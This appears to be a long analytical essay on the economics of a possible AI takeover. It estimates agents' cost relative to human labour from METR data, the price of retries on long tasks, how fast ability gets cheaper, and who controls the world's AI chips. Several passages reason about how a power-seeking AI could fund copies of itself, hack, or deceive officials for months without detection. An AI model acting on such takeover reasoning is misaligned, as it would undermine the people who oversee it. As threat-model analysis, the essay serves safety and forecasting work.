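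Someone also has to check the work. If the 10,000 employees of the leading AI companies had to supervise 7 million AI workers, each would be responsible for 700 of them, and checking each one for five minutes a day would take 58 hours. In practice, customers do the checking. A client who gives Fable 5.2 a hundred projects like those in the index can expect about 41 good results, but may have to inspect all hundred to find them. None of the estimates accounts for that inspection. An AI working against its developers could not leave the checking to customers, so it would have to use some of its own computing power to find its mistakes.

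## Whether AI agents stay cheaper than people on longer tasks

An AI trying to take power would have to carry out plans that last months, but most measurements of AI agents cover tasks that take a person minutes or hours. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario could fund their expansion by doing longer tasks only if they stayed cheaper than people. Two analyses of METR's data on software agents reached opposite conclusions about how the cost of agents relative to people changes as tasks get longer.

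### Ord's hourly rates

Between 2019 and 2025, METR's time horizons for the best models grew from seconds to hours. Over the same period, model size grew about 4,000-fold and tokens used per task about 100,000-fold. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord suspected that lavish spending partly explained the longer horizons. He compared the best agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

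Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at the limit of its time horizon, divided by the hours that task takes a person. If the task takes a person two hours and the run costs $20, the agent's hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

METR's total spending could not give him this figure, because METR lets agents work until more computation stops helping, and sometimes for long after that. He turned instead to a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which shows how each model's time horizon lengthens as its budget per task rises. For people the line is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves climb steeply and then flatten. Ord marked two points on each curve:

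- At the "sweet spot", the hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, doubling the budget no longer doubles the time horizon.
- At the "saturation point", a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it falls roughly where the curves go flat.

At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more near the limits of their ability. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. On tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

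Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour at both points on the curve. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expected practical uses of agents to fall further behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledged several weaknesses. The chart covered only a few models, and he compared the points by eye without fitting a trend. Some agents did not submit answers until the budget had nearly run out, which distorts the ends of their curves. METR had also estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, an older and unusually expensive model, so Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. This last problem is serious because it affects o3 and GPT-5, which contributed most to the upward pattern.

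### Three per cent of human cost

A 2026 reanalysis used METR's records of individual attempts instead of the chart. For each model, it took the tasks the model had completed that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its time horizon. It then divided the agent's token bill for each task by what a person would have cost. For the frontier models of early 2026, the typical ratio was about 3%. At $120 an hour, a person would charge $240 for a two-hour task that the agent did for about $7. The ratio did not trend upward across successive models, even as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

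The reanalysis also asked how fast time horizons would have grown if companies had refused to spend more than a fixed share of human cost. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task for which this chance is at least 50%:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success stays under the cap

The horizon doubled about every three months with no cost cap, and at almost the same rate with a cap of 1/32 of human cost. That cap ruled out some models and shortened the horizons of others, but enough recent models stayed under it to sustain the rate.

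The 3% figure is rough. It covers only successes, and agents probably succeed most often on the cheapest tasks of any given length. Including failures raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but hardly changed it for most other models. The token costs are also estimates. METR's records did not separate input from output tokens, so the reanalysis assumed equal amounts of each. If the agents used mostly input tokens, as those in Bai and colleagues' experiment did, this assumption overstates their costs, because input tokens are cheaper.

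The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in METR's human task times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the human cost would put the ratio between about 1.3% and 7%. The people METR timed were also new to each project, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and an experienced employee would often be faster. If an employee needed only a third of the time, the agent would cost 9% as much. Even combined, these errors would leave the agents much cheaper than people.

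### Why the two results differ

Ord divided a budget by a time horizon, but the budget in METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any one task, and many tasks need far less. METR calculates the time horizon by fitting a single curve to the agent's results on tasks of every length. Once an agent can do most of the tasks near its horizon that it will ever be able to do, a larger budget helps mainly by letting it finish a few much longer tasks. Those successes raise the horizon slightly, and Ord's method then divides the price of a long task by the length of a shorter one.

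GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task before its time horizon reached that range. Above $10, its horizon grew from about two hours to three and a half, mostly because of expensive successes on tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. The reanalysis also applied a simplified version of Ord's method to newer data and got hourly costs of $5 to $59, which were 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful tasks near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models could easily create a false trend.

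The reanalysis gives a better estimate of what an employer would pay for ordinary work at the limit of an agent's ability. Ord's rates are closer to the budget needed to get the last bit of ability out of a model, which could matter to someone who needs one particular hard problem solved. For AIs that support themselves by selling their labour, the relevant figure is the average cost, which was a small fraction of human pay in METR's data. The ratio would have to rise more than 300-fold from 3% to reach the ten times human cost that Greenblatt assumed for the first expert-level AI.

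### Bigger tasks and bigger bills

Some of the disagreement comes from treating all increases in an agent's cost as the same. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt points out that the cost can rise because the agent is doing a larger task, or because it costs more per hour of human work it replaces. Suppose an agent costs 3% of a person's wage of $120 an hour. A one-hour task then costs $3.60 and a ten-hour task costs $36, but the cost of hiring the person also rises tenfold, so the ratio stays at 3%. If the ten-hour task cost $360 instead, the ratio would rise to 30%, and another tenfold increase in the ratio would make the agent more expensive than the person.

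Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second kind of increase, which cannot go on for long. He expects each model's cost to rise in proportion to the length of the task at first, as a person's does. Beyond some length, the model's performance levels off. In easily checked work, for example, it might then need eight times the computation to double its time horizon. A better model's cost stays proportional up to a greater task length, so it can take on longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost.

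Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of this sustainable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances probably came from using much more computation relative to human cost. His graphs only illustrate the idea with invented data, but the 3% result is evidence for it, because he predicted that the ratio would stay flat as tasks grew. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR quotes McFadyen and colleagues (2026), who found that newer models improved mainly because they could do more tasks and do them more reliably, and less because they were more efficient.

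### The budget above which people do better

METR's time-horizon tasks have a definite end, but research and engineering often don't. Someone trying to make a program faster can always look for one more improvement. For such work, METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the person does. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) is the person's, then

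expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants, who estimated they had spent about 140 hours on six improvements with a total speedup of 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every improvement from the published code. Together, the two sets of estimates suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

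METR then gave six models the code from the 78th record, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 H100s for experiments. Training times vary a little from run to run, so METR retested every apparent improvement many times.

| Model | Speedup that held up | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
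| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models, including GPT-5.2, had expenditure horizons of at least $600. With the full $10,000, people working at METR's estimated rate would have achieved about 4%.

The agents did worse at larger budgets because they ran short of good ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer thought around 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but described most of them as fiddling with knobs. METR compares such an agent to an apple-picker who can reach only the lower branches. The picker may clear those branches faster than a person would, but a second pass over the same tree yields less than the first.

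Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so in a $10,000 run the model cost only about $1,000 to $3,000. Cheaper tokens would therefore have made little difference. METR expected that a less wasteful setup would reduce the cost of the same improvements but not lead to many more.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost for people to achieve each 1%. If that cost were only $1,000, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would shrink to $120, while at $10,000 it would grow to $14,400. The test may also have put the agents at a slight disadvantage, because earlier AI systems had already contributed to the starting code and presumably made some of the easy gains.

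It is also out of date, since METR's test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), suggests that Fable 5 is considerably more useful for similar work than the older Opus 4.6. People had eight hours to make a training script run faster with help from one of the two models, and those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because people guided the work throughout, the pilot does not give an expenditure horizon for Fable 5 working alone.

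### The price of trying again

An agent that costs 3% of a person's pay can fail many times before the person becomes cheaper. How many times it has to try depends on how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fitted METR's data well. For every minute that a task would take a person, the agent runs the same small risk of failing. Its chance of success then halves with each additional time horizon, much as a radioactive material halves with each half-life. For a task of length t and an agent with time horizon h,

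- chance of success = 2^(−t/h)
- average number of attempts per success = 2^(t/h)
- cost ratio per success = c × 2^(t/h)

where c is the cost of one attempt as a share of human pay. If c is 0.03, a task five horizons long takes 32 attempts on average and costs 96% as much as a person. Beyond that point, people are cheaper.

If each attempt became ten times cheaper, the break-even task length would rise only from about five time horizons to a little over eight, while a tenfold increase in the time horizon would make it ten times as long. On long tasks, an agent's reliability therefore matters much more than its price per token.

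The rule of a constant failure rate is probably too pessimistic about long tasks. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data and argued that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the beginning is less likely to fail later. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that this is probably right. It changes the formula to

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

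where κ (kappa) is 1 if the failure rate is constant and smaller if the rate declines. The estimates for leading models are around 0.6 to 0.9, compared with 0.37 for people. The table shows what happens if κ is 0.7 and each attempt costs 3% of human pay.

| Length of task, in time horizons | Attempts, constant failure rate | Cost ratio | Attempts, declining failure rate | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
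| 1 | 2 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.24 | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.96 | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 31 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 | 280 | 8.5 |

The break-even point moves from five times the model's horizon to ten times, and it falls between 6 and 15 times across the estimates for κ. METR has few tasks many times longer than the best models' horizons, so both versions of the formula are guesses for the task lengths that matter most. The constant rate also fits short tasks poorly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose much more between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

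Both versions also treat every attempt as independent. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. Suppose an employer gives such an agent four attempts at each task before turning to a person, and each attempt at a variable task has a 50% chance of success. The agent will make 2.3 attempts per task on average, at a total of 7% of the cost of using people for everything. People will still have to do 35% of the tasks, which brings the total cost to 42%, and more retries would barely reduce it. An AI working in secret would have nobody to take over the tasks it always fails.

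The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt has worked. METR's tasks are scored automatically, so detecting a failure costs nothing, but on other tasks somebody has to check. If checking each result takes a person 10% of the task's length, an attempt costs 13% of human pay instead of 3%, and with a constant failure rate the break-even point falls from five horizons to about three. Even if the AI were free, the break-even point would rise only to 3.3 horizons.

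Agents could check one another more cheaply, but copies of the same model tend to miss the same mistakes. If half of an agent's results are good and a second copy catches 45% of the bad ones, about a third of the results that pass are still bad, which a customer might accept for a lower price.

On the other hand, the formulas assume that an agent has to start over after every failure. If it can work in stages one horizon long, detect every failure at no cost and repeat only the failed stages, the project costs about 6% of human pay, whatever its length. Many software projects come close to this, because tests reveal most errors and engineers can return to the last working version. However, METR chooses long tasks that are hard to divide. A typical example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous repairs.

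### Plans that last months

Three months of full-time work is about 480 hours. It's unclear exactly how many time horizons that is, because METR's older tests are too easy to measure the best agents precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Three months is about 91 horizons at the bottom of that interval and about 7 at the top. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so newer models may already have much longer horizons on tasks of this kind.

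The next table gives the chance that one attempt at a 480-hour task succeeds, again with κ = 0.7 for the declining failure rate.

| Agent's time horizon | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,800 |
| 48 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32 |
| 160 hours | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4.5 |
| 480 hours | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

With a 16-hour horizon and a declining failure rate, the chance of success on the first few attempts would matter far more to a takeover plan than the cost per success. At $120 an hour, a person would cost $57,600 for the three months, so an agent at 3% of that would cost about $1,700 per attempt. The 1,800 attempts needed for one success would cost about $3 million, which is 54 times the cost of the person but a small sum for a government or a large AI company. However, a takeover plan cannot rely on that many attempts, because early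 failures might alert people to the danger.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. Growing from 16 to 480 hours takes about five doublings, or 20 months at that rate. ErnestScribbler found METR's work on the growth rate solid, since correcting for uncertainty in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

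But those horizons describe well-defined software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google on what AI accomplishes in the companies' own research. At an 80% success rate, METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. If a gap of that size also applied to the work a takeover requires, agents would need another five doublings, or 20 more months. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the usual extrapolations predict, so it could take longer.

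AI seems to be furthest behind on work that depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, tasks taken from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. A plan to gain and keep power over people would involve a great deal of judgement, with few automatic checks along the way.

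These limits would affect some parts of a takeover much more than others. An AI that wanted to earn money could stick to tasks within its time horizon, where its work might cost 6% of human pay, even counting one failed attempt for each success. If customers paid full human rates for the good work and did not mind the failures, each copy could earn enough to run itself and about 15 more. Hacking also suits agents that fail often, as long as the failures go unnoticed. But an AI that had to deceive the same officials for months, or choose when to act openly, would get little feedback and perhaps only one attempt. An AI with a short time horizon could therefore afford to run many copies of itself long before any of them could reliably carry out such a plan.

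## How quickly an expensive ability becomes cheap

The first AI that can carry out a long and dangerous plan might cost far more to run than the people it could replace. Greenblatt assumed that the first expert-level AI would cost ten times as much as a human, and by Ord's comparison, o3's most expensive setting cost about a thousand times what a person would charge. An AI that expensive can exist only in small numbers and cannot pay for its own expansion. How long this lasts depends on how fast the cost of a *fixed* ability falls, which can happen even while the newest models stay expensive.

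### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Distillation is one way to make an ability cheaper. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning, and the small model needs less arithmetic for each token. DeepMind did something similar when it trained its Go network on the results of long searches.

Developers can also train models to reach an answer with less reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost around three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

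Better serving software lets the same chips generate more tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, so reading the large model's parameters once can produce several tokens. Other methods compress the key-value cache or read only part of it, so the chips can run more copies of the model at once.

Newer chips also lower the cost, because each operation is cheaper and recent designs suit inference better. These savings multiply, so if smaller models, shorter reasoning, better software and better chips each halved the cost in a year, the same job would cost a sixteenth as much.

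### Ord's argument for a lasting cost

In October 2025 Ord gave a reason to expect high running costs to persist. Much of the recent progress had come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Ord argued that this mainly teaches a model to make good use of longer outputs. He compared a Claude model that had this training with the model he took to be its starting point. The score on one set of hard maths problems rose by 34 percentage points, but by only 6 when he held the length of the answers fixed. The other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. This longer reasoning has to be paid for at every use, so its cost can't be spread over more customers the way the cost of training can.

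Ord also thought that reinforcement learning was a poor way to buy ability directly. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two graphs of scores on AIME, an American maths competition for school students. With 100 times as much inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training therefore gained about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference, so going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many tenfold increases:

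- through inference: 10 × 10 = 100 times as much
- through reinforcement learning: 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 times as much

Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. Ord expected that to end soon, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn more computation into more ability.

Epoch AI agreed that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but thought the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure was weak. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the graphs' horizontal axes, and Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one set of experiments, at a much smaller scale than o1, scores rose more than twice as steeply with one method of reinforcement learning as with another.

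The more important disagreement is about how long an ability stays expensive. Ord's analysis of agents' hourly costs covered only models that were among the best when they came out, so it could not show how cheap the same abilities became later. Epoch AI very roughly estimated that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At those rates, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Ord's argument therefore applies well to the newest abilities but poorly to abilities that are a few years old.

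### Thirteenfold a year

Seven months later, Epoch AI made a more careful estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The paper reports the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in maths and 7- to 10-fold in games. In one extreme case, answering 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents per question.

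Other studies mostly agree on the order of magnitude. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of a given ability fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* (2025) found that the cost of a given score on WeirdML, a programming benchmark, often fell more than 100-fold in two years, or at least tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* gives an older range of 9- to 900-fold a year, which is less useful because it covers the price per token and ignores how many tokens a model uses.

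A single company can cut costs this much in months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its best model, in September 2026. By the end of that month, its smaller GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower on a broad index of ability and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra, according to *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

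### From a rate to a delay

Suppose an AI starts at R times human cost and the cost of its ability falls by a factor of f each year. After t years the cost ratio is R ÷ f^t. It reaches 1, the point where the AI costs the same as a person, after

**years = log(R) ÷ log(f)**

The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario must make a profit in order to multiply. Parity isn't enough for that, so the table also gives the delay until the ratio reaches 0.1.

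| Starting cost ratio | Years to parity, 13-fold / 5-fold yearly fall | Years to a ratio of 0.1, 13-fold / 5-fold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 2.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 / 2.9 | 2.7 / 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 / 4.3 | 3.6 / 5.7 |

The delay grows slowly with the starting cost. Making the first system ten times as expensive adds less than a year at the faster rate and about 17 months at the slower one.

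A constant rate is a simplification, however. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those values and then stays at 4.7, parity takes about seven months from a ratio of 10, 1.4 years from 100, and 2.7 years from 1,000. Greenblatt expected a shorter shortage, perhaps three months or less, because he assumed AI would be speeding up the research.

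The cost also falls unevenly. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), Epoch AI's full study found costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The threefold saving between o4-mini and GPT-5.2 may therefore be a poor guide to the savings at other scores on the same test. Someone planning around an average rate could see almost no change for a year, then see costs fall within a few months to a level they had expected later.

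An ability may also be cheap as soon as it appears. On METR's software tasks, agents working near the limit of what they can do typically cost about 3% as much as people.

### What people could do in the meantime

A delay of two or three years would give safety researchers the period of study that Ord hoped for, and the developer could improve its monitoring and security before the system spread. The research would be expensive, though. At $50,000 per run, a $10 million budget would buy 200 runs. If the price fell tenfold in a year, the same budget would then buy 2,000, but other people could afford many more runs too.

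Someone also has to discover that the ability exists, and ordinary use will not reveal it if hardly any customer can afford it. Cheap tests can also understate what a model can do. On the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at the lowest effort setting, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at the highest, for $10.04.

Testers could get an early warning by spending more than customers do. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a test at 169 times the normal budget should show roughly what ordinary users will be able to afford in two years. It could still miss abilities that require a better model, since spending more on an existing one eventually stops helping.

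Developers would keep releasing better models during the delay. On the day OpenAI released the Sol model that matched GPT-6 Astra, it also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher. New models can also cost more than the ones they replace. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task at its highest setting, compared with $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best. Ord's reasoning about prices suggests why frontier costs might stay high. If a token becomes ten times cheaper, a developer can use ten times as many on each task without raising the price.

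A system's cost might take 1.8 years to fall from 100 times human cost to parity, and developers would probably release several generations of better models in that time. Precautions designed for the first system would then have to work against many cheap copies of it and a few copies of a more capable model. A developer could use the time to prepare for both, but only if it tested the new models as well as the old one.

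The delay also affects who can run the system. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. On those figures, an ability that started at a ratio of 100 could spread beyond the large AI companies before it reached parity. More recent tests suggest a longer lag for demanding work. In October 2026 the best models with downloadable weights scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' index, 26 points behind Opus 5.5, even counting models far too large for a home computer.

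### Reasons the trend may mislead

Benchmarks probably overstate how fast useful work gets cheaper, because distilled models tend to do better on them than in general use. The October version of Artificial Analysis' index was the first to rely mostly on tests with secret questions or answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points on the previous version to 12. Some of that growth could come from the choice of new tests, which included more scientific work by agents, but the gap would also be expected to grow if public tests had overstated the abilities of cheaper models.

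*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate, based on list prices across the market, adjusted for ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given ability fell by only about 40% a year, and it did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Leaving out six benchmarks that models may have seen in training lowered the estimate to about 30% a year, though the ranking of models hardly changed. At 40% a year, an AI that started out costing 100 times as much as a human would take nine years to cost the same.

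That would be a very different future, but Zhu's figure covers typical models, whereas anyone trying to run as many copies as possible would choose the cheapest model that could do the job. The figure is also a price per token, so it misses savings from shorter reasoning. Zhu's data did not establish a fall in the price per completed task, but they included only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had found to be the cheapest for their ability, and Zhu says the data cannot be used to test the 13-fold estimate. Epoch AI's measure is better for estimating the number of copies, as long as the cheap models can do the same work.

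Heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle, so a cheap model may not fully replace an expensive one. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra overall, but it scored three points lower than the previous Sol on a separate index for coding agents, mainly because it more often left important facts out of its answers. On long tasks, a small loss of reliability can cancel a large saving. Suppose a cheap model costs a tenth as much per attempt but has half the time horizon. If each model fails at a constant rate, the better model needs 16 attempts on average to complete a task four times as long as its horizon, and the cheap model needs 256. The cheap model then costs 1.6 times as much per success.

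Prices can also move differently from costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, which would explain why prices fall fastest at first. In that case, the early price would overstate the developer's cost, and an AI in control of the developer's chips would not have to wait as long as customers for the ability to become cheap. One reader of their article countered that investors' money lets AI companies sell below cost, so some of the fall in prices may come from a growing subsidy. Both could be true at different times. A shortage of chips could also push prices up even while the computation needed for each task fell.

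Epoch AI expects that below some number of parameters, a model is too small to be a capable general agent, however its developer trains it. Nobody knows where that limit is, but shrinking models could not sustain the recent trend alone for long. Cutting Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters 13-fold each year would leave 8 billion after one year and about 600 million after two. Shortening the reasoning has a limit too, since a long task requires a minimum number of steps. Once developers reached both limits, further cost reductions would have to come from software and chips. An ability that needed a large model and many steps could then stay expensive for longer than the table suggests.

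## How much computing power exists and who controls it

Better models and software let each chip run more AI workers, but the size of the workforce also depends on how many chips there are and who can use them. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running yet. About 16 million were in operation if a chip typically takes three months to go from sale to use, and only about 12 million if it takes six. The sales total also includes chips that their owners have since retired, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* argues that this makes little difference, because most of the world's AI computing power is less than two years old.

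Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these companies and from smaller specialists. A cloud company can therefore often switch off a model that it did not build, and a developer that wants more chips has to negotiate for them.

### What the leading developers use

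The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025. The shares assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Share of world total | Research and training, or serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% | About half each |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% | Perhaps 1 million for research and training |
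| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% | Most spending on research and training |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% | No estimate |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% | No estimate |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the most reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million chips, very close to the power-based estimate. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its investors. In the memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of its own, yet Anthropic reportedly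 spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the AI lab.

Only a small part of the research half goes on training the models that customers eventually use. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments and on models that the companies never released. If that was still true of OpenAI in 2025, its final training runs used less than an eighth of its total computing power. A developer that stopped its research to run as many copies of a model as possible could therefore use many more chips than the older estimates assumed, because those estimates usually counted only the training cluster.

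The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, said the company's models are now essentially always in training, and that people should stop talking about training versus inference (Muppidi, *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*).

Together, the five developers used about 38% of the chips in operation. Much of the rest is used to select adverts and posts for social media, run open-weight models, or serve companies that rent chips through the cloud for their own purposes. A developer with enough money could gain the use of much of this capacity.

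### AI 2027's supply forecast

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The forecast for 2025 falls between the 16 million that were probably running and the 20 million that chipmakers had sold.

The later figures look somewhat low. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chipmakers would sell about 33 million more in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million, and then to about 136 million at the end of 2027. To reach Dean's 100 million, sales would need to grow only about 40% in 2027.

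Growth could slow before then. It was around sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull while Nvidia moves to its new Rubin chips. Other suppliers are still speeding up. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). That is more than all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

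Dean also expected the leading developer to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. OpenAI's computing power would have to grow 3- to 3.4-fold a year to reach that, and it grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. So hardware is on or slightly ahead of the schedule in AI 2027, while Kokotajlo now expects the automated coder more than a year later than in the scenario. If both hold, when the first automated coder arrives there will be two or three times as many chips as AI 2027 assumed.

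### What could slow the supply

An AI chip needs a processor, fast memory stacked beside it, and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the two with thousands of tiny connections. Dean thought memory and packaging would be the main limits until 2027. Processor production had plenty of room to grow, because in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the processors. Dean calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would use no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027. After 2027, he expected limits on processor production to slow growth in the number of chips from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving at the usual 1.35-fold a year, annual sales of computing power would then grow only about 1.7-fold a year, down from 2.2-fold.

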